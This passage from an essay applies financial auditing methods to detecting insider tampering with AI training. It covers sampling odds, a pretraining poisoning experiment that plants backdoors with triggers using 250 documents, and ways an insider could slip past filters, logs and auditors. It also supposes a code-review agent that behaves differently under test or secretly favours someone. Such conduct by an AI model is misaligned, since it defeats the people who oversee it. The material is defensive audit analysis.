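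All these figures assume random selection. Five of the firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues also allow "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without a deliberate pattern or random numbers. The survey cites evidence that auditors struggle to do this without bias. Someone planning to tamper with training could exploit that bias, for instance if auditors tended to skip small changes with dull descriptions. Random numbers are easy to generate, so an auditor of AI training has no reason to use haphazard selection.

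### One malicious change among 4,000

Suppose that one of the invented developer's 4,000 changes was malicious and the other 3,999 were fine. A random sample of 25 would include the malicious change 0.6 percent of the time (25 divided by 4,000), and a sample of 60 would include it 1.5 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of including it, the auditor would have to examine 3,800 changes. The formula for clean samples doesn't work here because it assumes a population much larger than the sample. It would give a sample size of almost 12,000, about three times the number of changes.

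Carelessness is much easier to find. If reviewers had forgotten to approve one change in ten, there would be 400 deviations, and the same sample size of 25 would include at least one of them 93 percent of the time. A sample this size gives a fair estimate of how often something happens, but it is very unlikely to include something that happened only once.

An insider might need more than one change, which would help the auditor a little. If a hidden loyalty depended on five changes, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 7 percent of the time. The auditor would still have to examine about 1,800 changes to have a 95 percent chance of including one.

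Even if the sample includes the malicious change, the auditor may not notice it. If a second person approved the change, whether or not they knew it was malicious, an auditor inspecting the log would count it as clean. She could hope to catch it only if she reperformed the review and understood the code better than the reviewer had.

A common way of handling deviations could also go wrong. Two firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues said that an auditor who finds a deviation can sometimes double the sample and, if she finds no more, conclude that the control works. This is reasonable if someone forgot to click a button. But if the one deviation was the sabotage, finding only innocent changes in a larger sample should not reassure her. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors should also consider the cause of each deviation. An auditor of AI training should find out what every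 unapproved change did before concluding anything from how rare such changes are.

Financial auditors can accept the limits of sampling more easily than auditors of AI training can. It usually takes many small errors to make a large company's accounts materially wrong, and auditors examine the largest items individually instead of sampling them. A malicious change to training may matter even if it is small and made only once. An insider can also study how auditors work and make the change where they are least likely to look, whereas accidental errors occur independently of the audit.

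Sampling still has some value against tampering. If reviewers at the hypothetical developer often skipped their work, an insider could get a bad change into a model without deceiving anybody. Finding no exceptions in a sample of sixty items makes such widespread neglect unlikely. That result is evidence that tampering would have been difficult, but it shows almost nothing about whether anyone succeeded.

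Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors justify sampling by weighing the cost of examining every item against the harm of a wrong conclusion. If the balance does not justify accepting some uncertainty, they must examine every item. The standard describes this as rare in financial audits, but it may be the normal case for changes that could plant a hidden loyalty.

### Two hundred and fifty documents among one billion

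The problem is worse for training data because there is so much more of it. An experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests how few documents an insider might need to poison a model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published it in October 2025, and it was then the largest experiment on poisoning during pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Larger models received more text, as they would in practice, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

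The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into each training set. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough to cause this, but 250 were enough for every size of model. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

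The attack's success therefore depended on the number of doctored documents rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of doctored examples needed.

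The figure of 250 documents is an illustration, not an estimate of how many a real loyalty would take. The researchers left open whether more complex behavior would take more documents, and they did not test whether a trigger planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the switch to German, and earlier studies of how long such triggers last are inconclusive. The leading commercial models are also probably far larger than 13 billion weights. But an earlier experiment the researchers cite, which came somewhat closer to a loyalty, used as few as 100 doctored examples in fine-tuning to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

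Suppose an insider hid 250 documents among the invented developer's one billion. A random sample of one million documents would include at least one of them about 22 percent of the time, because 1 − (1 − 0.001)^250 ≈ 0.22. At one minute per document, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to read that sample. For a 95 percent chance, the sample would need about 12 million documents, which would take the same person about 100 years to read.

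The reader would also have to recognize a doctored document. Several hundred random word fragments might stand out, but a forum post praising a particular politician would not. If a reader recognized only half of the doctored documents, the chance of finding one in a sample of a million would fall from 22 percent to about 12 percent. Souly and colleagues also cite a method of teaching a model a response that never appears in the training data, so searching the data for that response would find nothing.

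The size of the dataset also matters in a way that financial auditors are not used to. In ordinary sampling, the size of the population has almost no effect on the size of the sample unless the population is very small, and the formula for clean samples does not include it. But if an insider needs a fixed number of documents, the sample must grow in proportion to the dataset. With 100 million documents, the auditor would need to read about 1.2 million for a 95 percent chance of including one of the insider's 250. With one billion, she would need to read about 12 million, while the insider would still need only 250.

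### Checking every item automatically

Instead of sampling, a program could compare all 4,000 changes at the hypothetical developer with the approval records. It could list every change that had no approval, was approved by its own author, or was edited after approval. If the list of changes was complete, the program would find a single unapproved change as easily as 400.

Financial auditors have been moving slowly away from sampling. The FRC found that all seven firms had invested in software for analyzing whole populations, but that sampling was still prevalent. One firm imagined that sampling would become a "last resort", but even the firms that were moving away from using it to check accounts expected to keep using it to test controls. One obstacle is that many clients cannot supply good enough data. An AI developer should have less trouble supplying it, because its code repository already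 records the author, reviewer and time of each change in a standard form.

Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI developers to combine continuous automated monitoring with extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident. For training, a program could check approvals every day, and the auditor could trace the whole chain of records before each release.

However, a program that compares records cannot determine whether an approved change was harmless. The PCAOB's sampling standard describes a similar limit in human auditors, who can examine every item and still fail to recognize what is wrong with one of them. Human auditors could still try to catch harmful code by rereading all 4,000 changes, which would take about as long as the original reviews, or one auditor's working year. That would be a large expense for an ordinary SOC 2 examination, but a small one compared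 with the cost of training a leading model.

Only software can read an entire training dataset, and because doctored documents are so rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real finds. Suppose a filter caught all 250 doctored documents in the invented developer's dataset and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the ordinary ones. It would flag about one million ordinary documents, or 4,000 for every doctored one, which is more than any auditor could read.

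The developer could instead delete everything the filter flagged, which would remove only 0.1 percent of its data. This might be the most practical defense, although nobody would learn that an insider had tried anything. It assumes that the filter catches all 250, but an insider with access to the filter could test documents against it in advance and keep only those that passed.

Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has an advantage because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterward. To benefit from this, the developer would have to keep its old datasets so that auditors could scan them again with filters that did not exist when the insider acted. It should also prevent the people who assemble the data from running the filters.

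### Choosing the riskiest items

Auditors can also focus on the items most likely to be wrong. Thomson Reuters' *Sample and test options*, a help page for audit software, describes a typical approach in which auditors test all significant and unusual items and sample from the rest according to a risk score.

At the invented developer, the auditor might pick 400 of the year's changes, including changes to reward signals and the data mix, changes that went through an emergency procedure, and anything staff added after the final tests. If there were a 70 percent chance that a malicious change would fall into this group, examining all 400 would give her a 70 percent chance of looking at it, compared with 10 percent for 400 changes picked at random.

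The result depends entirely on the 70 percent figure, which is made up, and no auditor could currently replace it with a real one. Financial auditors know what suspicious journal entries look like because they can study decades of fraud cases, but nobody has a comparable record of tampering with AI training. An insider who knew the selection rules could also avoid selection by submitting the change in an ordinary week, through a busy account, in a part of the code that the auditor considered low-risk.

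The auditor should therefore keep her selection rules secret from the developer's staff and add a random sample from the other 3,600 changes. Only the random sample supports a conclusion about changes she did not examine. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, a sample should be representative of the population, and changes she chose because they looked suspicious are not representative.

### Unannounced tests

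An insider can more easily bypass a control undetected if the tests are predictable. Under AS 2201, an auditor may test a control partway through the year and then gather any further evidence needed for the remaining months. If the risk seems low, asking staff whether anything has changed may be enough for those months. An insider at the invented developer who noticed that the auditor always came in September could wait until October to bypass the control. AS 2201 tells auditors to vary the timing, amount and type of their tests from year to year, partly to prevent this.

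Unannounced audits add most to observation, the kind of test that staff can most easily distort by being more careful than usual. An auditor who joined a code reviewer without notice would learn more than one who had booked the visit a month ahead. Surprise would not improve the odds of finding a malicious change by random sampling. Sixty changes drawn at random from the whole year would include a single malicious one 1.5 percent of the time, whether or not staff expected the auditor.

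### Planted violations

None of these methods measures how often a reviewer who examines a malicious change would recognize it. An auditor could measure this by planting harmless violations and counting how many the reviewers catch. Many companies already test their staff similarly by sending them fake phishing emails.

Suppose the auditor submitted 20 changes to the invented developer's scoring program, each with a disguised flaw that gave slightly higher scores to answers favoring a fictional company. If the reviewers caught all 20, she could use the formula for clean samples to say with 95 percent confidence that they would miss fewer than about 14 percent of such changes. To lower that limit to 5 percent, she would need to plant 59, and the reviewers would have to catch them all. Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed objective and asked teams to find it, applying the same idea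 to a finished model.

The result would hold only for violations like the ones the auditor planted. A real insider might have spent months disguising a change, far longer than the afternoon she spent on each of hers. She would also need safeguards to keep planted flaws out of real training runs. Before the test, she should give a sealed list of the planted changes to someone outside the training department. Otherwise, an insider caught by a reviewer could claim to have been part of the test. The exercise would reveal little about how the people who authorized it behave, because they would know about it.

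Planted violations would be especially easy to use on AI agents that review code. The auditor could run thousands of doctored changes through the same agent in a day, and if it caught about 3,000 without a miss, that would support a miss rate below 0.1 percent. But an agent might recognize the test and behave differently on real changes. An agent with a hidden loyalty would be even harder to expose, because it could catch every flaw that favored the fictional company and still approve one that favored the person it served.

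## Checking evidence that the audited company produced itself

The developer supplies the list of changes or training runs that sampling and automated checks both start from. Financial auditors also work from company lists, but banks, customers and suppliers hold matching records of many of the transactions. Most records about AI training exist only inside the company that did the training.

At the invented developer, the auditor would depend on management for five things, each of which could mislead her:

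- The system description determines where she looks. It might leave out a research cluster that can write to the same storage as the main one.
- The lists of changes, runs and datasets determine what she can select.
- The logs show who did what, unless someone with administrator rights has edited them.
- Explanations tell her why a record looks odd. An engineer may repeat in good faith what an executive told him.
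- Access to staff determines whom she can question. Management could offer her a well-briefed spokesperson instead of the person who ran the job.

Access to staff may matter more than it seems. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask is no better off than one with no documents. That is an exaggeration, since a program could check a million approval records. But it could not work out why a team had abandoned a dataset, which someone on the team could probably explain in five minutes.

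### Testing accuracy and completeness

The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, ranks evidence by its source. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from the company. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence she obtains indirectly, and an original document is more reliable than a copy. Company records are more reliable when the controls over them work well.

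An auditor who relies on information from the company must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that ensure this. She must also judge whether it is detailed enough for her purpose. For example, a list of training runs without start times would be hard to compare with other records. The AICPA's attestation standards contain a similar requirement, which would also apply to a SOC 2 examination of training.

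Accuracy and completeness need tests in opposite directions. To test accuracy, the auditor picks entries from the list and looks for what each one describes. At the hypothetical developer, she might pick a run from the register and find its launch record, checkpoints and dataset. These tests could all succeed even if the register omitted a run, so to test completeness she starts with evidence outside the register. She might pick a checkpoint from storage, or an hour of activity on a group of chips, and look for the corresponding run in the register.

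A list can also be incomplete because of how staff produced it. If an engineer exports all jobs with the status "completed", the list will omit a job that someone canceled after saving its weights. The auditor should read the search that produced the list and watch someone run it, or run it herself.

A recent change to AS 1105 covers outside information that reaches the auditor through the company, such as a supplier's invoice in the company's own files. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, the auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must also either check whether the company modified it or test the controls meant to prevent changes. The rule would apply to a cloud bill that the hypothetical developer forwarded to its auditor.

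### Using internal auditors and specialists

Under AS 2201, an outside auditor can use tests done by a company's internal auditors, other employees or contractors if they are both competent and objective. She should not use work from anyone who is weak in one of these, however strong they are in the other. The riskier the control, the more of the testing she should do herself. She must also repeat some of the internal auditors' tests, and she remains solely responsible for the opinion.

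Internal auditors at the hypothetical developer could reasonably check whether managers had signed the monthly reviews of access rights. The outside auditor should test changes to the reward signals herself, because an insider would gain most from those changes. If the founders could dismiss the head of internal audit, she should rely on that department even less.

Work by the company's own specialists raises a different problem. Suppose the hypothetical developer's researchers wrote in a report that they had searched the released model for hidden objectives and found none. Before using the report as evidence, the auditor would have to assess the researchers' skill and their ties to the company, test the data they used, and evaluate their methods and assumptions. She would probably need a researcher of her own. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development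 team, because a team cannot audit a role it does not understand. Auditing a leading AI developer would therefore mean finding experts in pretraining, reward design and chip clusters who neither work for the company nor hold its shares.

### A run that is missing from the register

Suppose an insider at the invented developer retrained a finished checkpoint for six hours on 256 chips and kept the job out of the run register, which lists 40 other large runs. An auditor could examine all 40, find every approval in order, and still miss the 41st because it was never in the register.

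She could look for the missing job in the developer's own job logs, as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends, but the same insider might have edited those. A comparison with the cloud provider's records would be stronger. In this invented example, the developer rents 8,000 chips for the whole year:

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity on the provider's records | 70,080,000 |
| The 40 runs in the register | 52,000,000 |
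| Small experiments and tests in the job logs | 14,000,000 |
| Idle time and failures | 3,880,000 |
| Unexplained | 200,000 |

The unexplained amount is about 0.3 percent of the total, which a financial auditor might ignore. But the secret job used 1,536 chip-hours (256 × 6), so the unexplained amount is enough for 130 such jobs. The auditor should therefore compare individual machines and times, not yearly totals. She would ask the provider which account used each machine and when, then look for a matching entry in the register or the job logs.

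The insider could also have recorded the six hours as idle time. If the developer pays for its chips whether or not it uses them, the bill would be the same. The auditor would need the provider's own measurements, such as how much power the machines drew, because chips use far more power when training a model than when idle.

Suppose every machine-hour matched. That would still leave several possibilities open:

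- The job might be in the register under a false description, such as "speed test".
- The insider might have used a second provider, the developer's own hardware or a personal account. Fine-tuning a model needs far less computing than pretraining it, though the insider would have to copy the weights out and back.
- The tampering might have happened inside one of the 40 approved runs.
- Someone at the provider might have helped. Some large cloud companies also own stakes in the AI developers they serve, so they are not entirely disinterested.

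Reconciling the register with outside records is still worth doing, because an insider who left a job out entirely would have to keep up the lie in several places. If a developer owns its data centers, the auditor has no outside provider to ask and might have to rely on the power company's meter readings, which cannot show individual jobs.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

The German payment company Wirecard shows what can happen when an auditor accepts evidence that the audited company controls. Wirecard claimed that business partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines processed payments for it where it had no license, and that a trustee held the resulting income in bank accounts in Asia. The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard for about a decade and gave it clean opinions for every year up to 2018.

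In June 2020, EY refused to sign Wirecard's 2019 financial statements because it could not confirm €1.9 billion in these bank accounts, about a quarter of the company's total assets. The money was supposed to be at two banks in the Philippines, but both said that Wirecard was not a customer and that documents bearing their names were false. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on June 25.

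The Financial Times reported that EY, in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018, did not ask a Singapore bank directly about up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold there. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Singapore later charged the trustee company's director with falsifying letters about the balances. Martin Wambach, who investigated the audits for the German parliament, concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on important questions.

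In April 2023, Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each, and barred EY for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other "public interest" clients. EY described the case as an elaborate fraud by people in several countries who set out to deceive it. That seems true, but asking the Singapore bank directly would have been routine.

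Each of the two Philippine banks suspected one of its own employees of helping to produce the false documents. Even an auditor who contacts a real bank can therefore get a false answer if she writes to the person her client suggests. Under the PCAOB's current standard on confirmations, AS 2310, the auditor must choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies herself. For cash, she must get a confirmation from whoever holds it or look directly at that party's records.

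An auditor of AI training should follow the same rule. A screenshot of the cloud provider's usage page from the invented developer would be like Wirecard's screenshots. The auditor should instead find her own contact in the provider's compliance department and have the records sent directly to her.

### Records made at the time

Accountants also prefer records made at the time of an event to explanations written afterward. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) applies this to the FRONTIER Act, US legislation on advanced AI. Germer considers the Act a meaningful step forward, but argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification.

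Records written in advance are more trustworthy mainly because their writers do not yet know what they will need to explain. Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical developer wrote on May 3 that a change to the scoring program should shorten answers and affect nothing else. If the model also began to favor one company's products, the auditor could compare that result with the note. If the engineer instead wrote the explanation in November, after the auditor had asked about those products, he could make it fit the result.

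Asking the reviewer later is also a poor substitute, because with 16 changes per working day, he is unlikely to remember in December why he approved one in February. If an AI agent did the review, the auditor may be unable to question it, because the developer may have retired that version of the model. The developer would need to have saved the agent's instructions, the material it read and its output.

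A record made at the time of a change can still be false, because an insider who wants to mislead an auditor can write an innocent reason that day as easily as six months later. But an insider who writes it that day has to plan the deception before knowing which changes will attract attention, and cannot adapt it to the auditor's questions. Both constraints disappear if the insider can alter old records without anyone noticing.

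### Four stronger kinds of evidence

An auditor can rely less on management by getting confirmation directly from a supplier. Three technical methods could also help, though each still requires her to trust someone.

A tamper-evident log uses digital fingerprints to reveal later changes. The system calculates the fingerprint of each entry from its text together with the fingerprint of the entry before it:

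fingerprintₙ = hash(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

If someone alters or deletes the February 3 entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, so the developer must send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, perhaps every hour. The auditor can then check that the log still produces the fingerprints she received. Organizations that issue security certificates for websites already use public logs built on a similar principle. However, the method cannot show that an entry was true, or that someone logged every job.

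Some chips can produce a hardware-signed record of the software they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses it to sign the record. If the signature is valid and the software's fingerprint matches that of the approved version, the auditor has evidence that does not depend on the developer's logs. Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature since its H100 generation.

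The weakness is that the developer often has the machines in its own building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read data passing between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the secret signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. They could then forge signed statements, including in systems that used Nvidia's protected chips. Intel and AMD responded that they do not design these features to withstand physical attacks. An auditor would therefore have to check who could open the servers as well as who could log in to them.

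To re-run part of the training, the auditor takes a saved checkpoint, applies the recorded code and data for the next few hundred steps, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. If someone had altered the weights in between without recording it, the two would differ.

Suppose one of the hypothetical developer's runs had 100,000 steps and a checkpoint every 500, dividing it into 200 segments. If one segment had been altered, re-running ten at random would take about 5 percent of the original computing and have a 5 percent chance of including it. Sampling has the same problem when one change among many is malicious. For short jobs, the auditor can avoid the problem by re-running everything. Repeating all of September's fine-tuning on 2,000 answers would take a tiny fraction of the computing used for pretraining.

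The developer should deposit fingerprints of all its checkpoints before the auditor chooses which segments to repeat. Otherwise, it could prepare clean checkpoints for those segments.

| Evidence | What it could prove | Main costs | Whom the auditor still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation from the cloud provider | Which account used which machines, and when | Staff time at the provider and the audit firm | The provider and the employee who answers |
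| Tamper-evident log | Nobody changed or deleted an entry after an outsider received its fingerprint | Little computing, plus an outsider to hold the fingerprints | Whoever wrote the entries |
| Hardware-signed record | A genuine chip ran approved software | Suitable chips, changes to the training software and some loss of speed | The manufacturer and whoever guards the machines |
| Re-running | The recorded code and data produce the saved weights | Computing in proportion to the steps repeated, plus storage for data and checkpoints | Whoever runs the machines for the test |

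None of the four would catch doctored documents that a reviewer had approved, and neither would the fingerprint checks at launch. A re-run with those documents would produce exactly the checkpoint the developer had saved.

### How well re-running works so far

Re-running a calculation on AI chips often gives a slightly different answer. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the total depends on the order in which the chip adds them, and that order can vary with how busy the machine is. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion weights the same question 1,000 times, at settings meant to make its answers repeatable, and got 80 different answers. After he changed the software to keep the order of the calculations constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version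 of the changed software took about 60 percent longer than the standard software.

An auditor could instead accept small differences, but an insider might then hide a change within the permitted margin. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), by Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh, describes a method that needs no margin. The original trainer records how it rounded certain numbers, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The method reproduced training exactly across different types of chip, but the largest model tested had only 117 million weights.

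*Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) describes a method in which two or more parties run the same training job with software that fixes the order of calculations. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step at which they disagree and repeats only the disputed calculation. The search can work by repeatedly halving the range of steps, which takes about 17 rounds for a run of 100,000 steps. The method works if at least one party is honest, but running the job twice roughly doubles the cost, so it might suit fine-tuning better than a large pretraining run.

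Most published error rates for larger models concern generating text, not updating weights. They are still relevant to training, because in reinforcement learning a model writes answers and then learns from their scores. *TOPLOC* (2025), by Jack Min Ong and colleagues at Prime Intellect, describes a method for checking which model wrote an answer. The method stores 258 bytes of data about the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens (word fragments) of text. In their tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Prime Intellect used it in 2025 to check answers from outside contributors' computers while training a model with 32 billion weights.

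These results are encouraging, but an insider who had studied the method might still find a way around it. The check also does not cover the scoring program, so it would not detect an insider who changed the rewards but let the right model write every answer.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a developer show that it had trained a model correctly without revealing the data or the weights. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). It took 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

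Brundage and colleagues recommend funding research and trials to make their two highest levels of audit feasible. In the meantime, an auditor could reasonably ask for tamper-evident logs and direct confirmations for every run, and repeat the short fine-tuning jobs in full.

### METR's access to Anthropic

AI developers have recently begun to show outsiders much more of their internal evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

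On October 15, Anthropic went further and started to give a METR team "employee-like" access, partly because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive information, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September not to redact a finding just because it was unfavorable.

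METR published two assessments on November 5, based on access that began before the October announcement. They show that such access can be very useful, but that the public may see little of the evidence.

METR checked a statement by management when it compared Anthropic's public report on the risks from automating its own research with a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report had put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version described a factor above two as "plausible", and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. An outsider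 with only the public version could not have found this difference between the two versions.

The other assessment measured how much faster Anthropic's research had become. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

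Accountants do not publish their working papers, but the PCAOB can inspect them. Nobody has a comparable right to see the evidence behind METR's redacted report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, and the company declined. In his letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked again for a confidential copy by December 11.

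Neither assessment was a control attestation. METR did not test whether Anthropic's staff had followed a set of controls throughout a period, and Anthropic had not asserted that nobody tampered with its training. METR also worked from the company's records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes. A control auditor who relied on the same benchmark scores would have to test whether they were accurate and complete, for example by rerunning some of the benchmarks and checking that no model was missing from the list.

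The October arrangement could be more useful for detecting tampering, because people with employee-like access can look for things that management did not think to mention. The team might notice a cluster of chips that was missing from every system description. But nobody is required to look for one, because the arrangement has no list of controls that the team must test.

### OpenAI's four assessors

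In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements on November 16 with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behavior; and Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the agreements' terms.

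| Assessor | Subject | Notable term | Difference from a control attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight in training, testing or internal use | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | It tests claims about models, not whether people followed controls |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access | It examines one run in depth, not every run in a period |
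| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | It reviews tests of behavior, not the controls over who can alter a model |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | It helps management improve its work and gives outsiders no opinion |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Their assignment comes closest in form because one of the four claims they will assess, that training "did not incentivize subversion", resembles a management assertion. They are looking for models that learned to scheme, not for insiders who taught them to, but they might come across signs of an insider because they will see training data and records of changes to training.

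Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can see the report in advance and ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment. METR also accepts none for its assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies provide access and free use of their models.

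Some of the terms favor the assessor. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar split, with full reports for boards and sometimes regulators, and shorter ones for the public. The full report would be of little use if its recipients had taken part in the tampering.

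OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and the partners are credible.

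Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But in a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the auditor would still list a deviation after the company had fixed its cause.

The rule about employee discussions could cause the most trouble in a search for tampering. Requiring independent evidence before publishing an engineer's claim is reasonable, since accountants cannot rely on inquiry alone either. But suppose an engineer at the invented developer told an assessor that a run was missing from the register, and the logs that could prove it were gone. Under terms like Apollo's, the assessor could publish the claim only if the company formally attested to it. If the company declined, the assessor could disclose the refusal and explain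 how it limited the conclusions, but could not tell readers about the missing run.

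## Grading control failures and writing the opinion

After testing, the auditor must grade each problem by how serious it is. The grades matter because, under Sarbanes-Oxley, a single material weakness is enough for an unfavorable opinion on a company's controls.

### Deficiencies, significant deficiencies and material weaknesses

Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, a company has a deficiency when the design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work.

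A deficiency becomes a material weakness if it leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get through. A significant deficiency is less severe, but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. A single missed step may not count as a deficiency, because controls provide only reasonable assurance and can be effective without working perfectly.

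The grade depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. To judge the likelihood, the auditor considers, for example, how easily someone could steal the asset and how much judgment goes into the figure. She does not have to express the likelihood as a percentage. To judge the size, she looks at the amounts and the number of transactions exposed to the problem.

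The grade does not depend on whether a misstatement occurred. A shop that leaves its safe unlocked every night has a serious problem even if nobody has stolen anything. In October 2018, Costco (2018) announced that it expected to report a material weakness in its general IT controls over user access and program changes. Some authorized users had overly broad privileges, but Costco had found no misstatements as a result.

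Actual wrongdoing can still make a control failure's grade more severe. AS 2201 treats any fraud by senior management as a sign of a material weakness, however small the amount. An auditor of AI training could reasonably apply the same rule to an executive who secretly bypassed the review of a training change, even if the change turned out to be harmless.

### Compensating controls and aggregation

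Another control can make up for a deficient one. If a clerk can both add a supplier and pay it, a manager's weekly review of all payments might catch a false supplier. Such a compensating control must be precise enough to catch a material misstatement. If $5 million would be material, a review of only differences above $20 million is not precise enough. The auditor's own tests do not count as compensating controls, because they are not part of the company's controls.

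Several deficiencies that affect the same account make a misstatement more likely, and together they may be a material weakness even if none of them would be one individually.

In 2004, nine audit firms, including the four largest, published a method for grading deficiencies, *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* (2004). The firms wrote it for an earlier standard that AS 2201 has replaced, but it illustrates how much financial grading relies on money. The auditor first estimates the gross exposure, meaning the total amount that the deficiency could affect. She then multiplies it by the highest deviation rate consistent with her sample:

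adjusted exposure = gross exposure × upper limit on the deviation rate

Suppose a control covers $200 million of invoices, and the auditor finds one deviation in a sample of 25. At 90 percent confidence, the true deviation rate could be as high as 14.7 percent, so the adjusted exposure is about $29 million. If $50 million would be material, the deficiency is not a material weakness. But the firms presumed that anything above 20 percent of the material amount, here $10 million, was more than inconsequential. It would therefore be a significant deficiency unless another control compensated for it.

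The original version of the framework for evaluating control deficiencies excluded general IT controls. According to *Auditors Issue Joint Framework for Evaluating Internal Control Deficiencies* (2005), the third and final version covered them, along with how to consider deficiencies in combination.

### What would be material in AI training?

The firms' calculation does not transfer to AI training. For the hypothetical developer's 4,000 changes, the same sample result would give an exposure of 588 changes. Dollars measure the size of a financial error, but no formula converts a number of changes into an amount of harm, because one small edit to a scoring program might affect a model's loyalties more than the other 587 changes combined.

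An AI auditor therefore needs a different threshold. Suppose she found three problems at the invented developer:

- One of the 40 large runs started without the required second approval.
- For three weeks in March, one administrator could alter both the training code and its logs.
- The developer had not recorded a fingerprint for 2 percent of its data files.

The table applies four possible thresholds for a material weakness to these findings.

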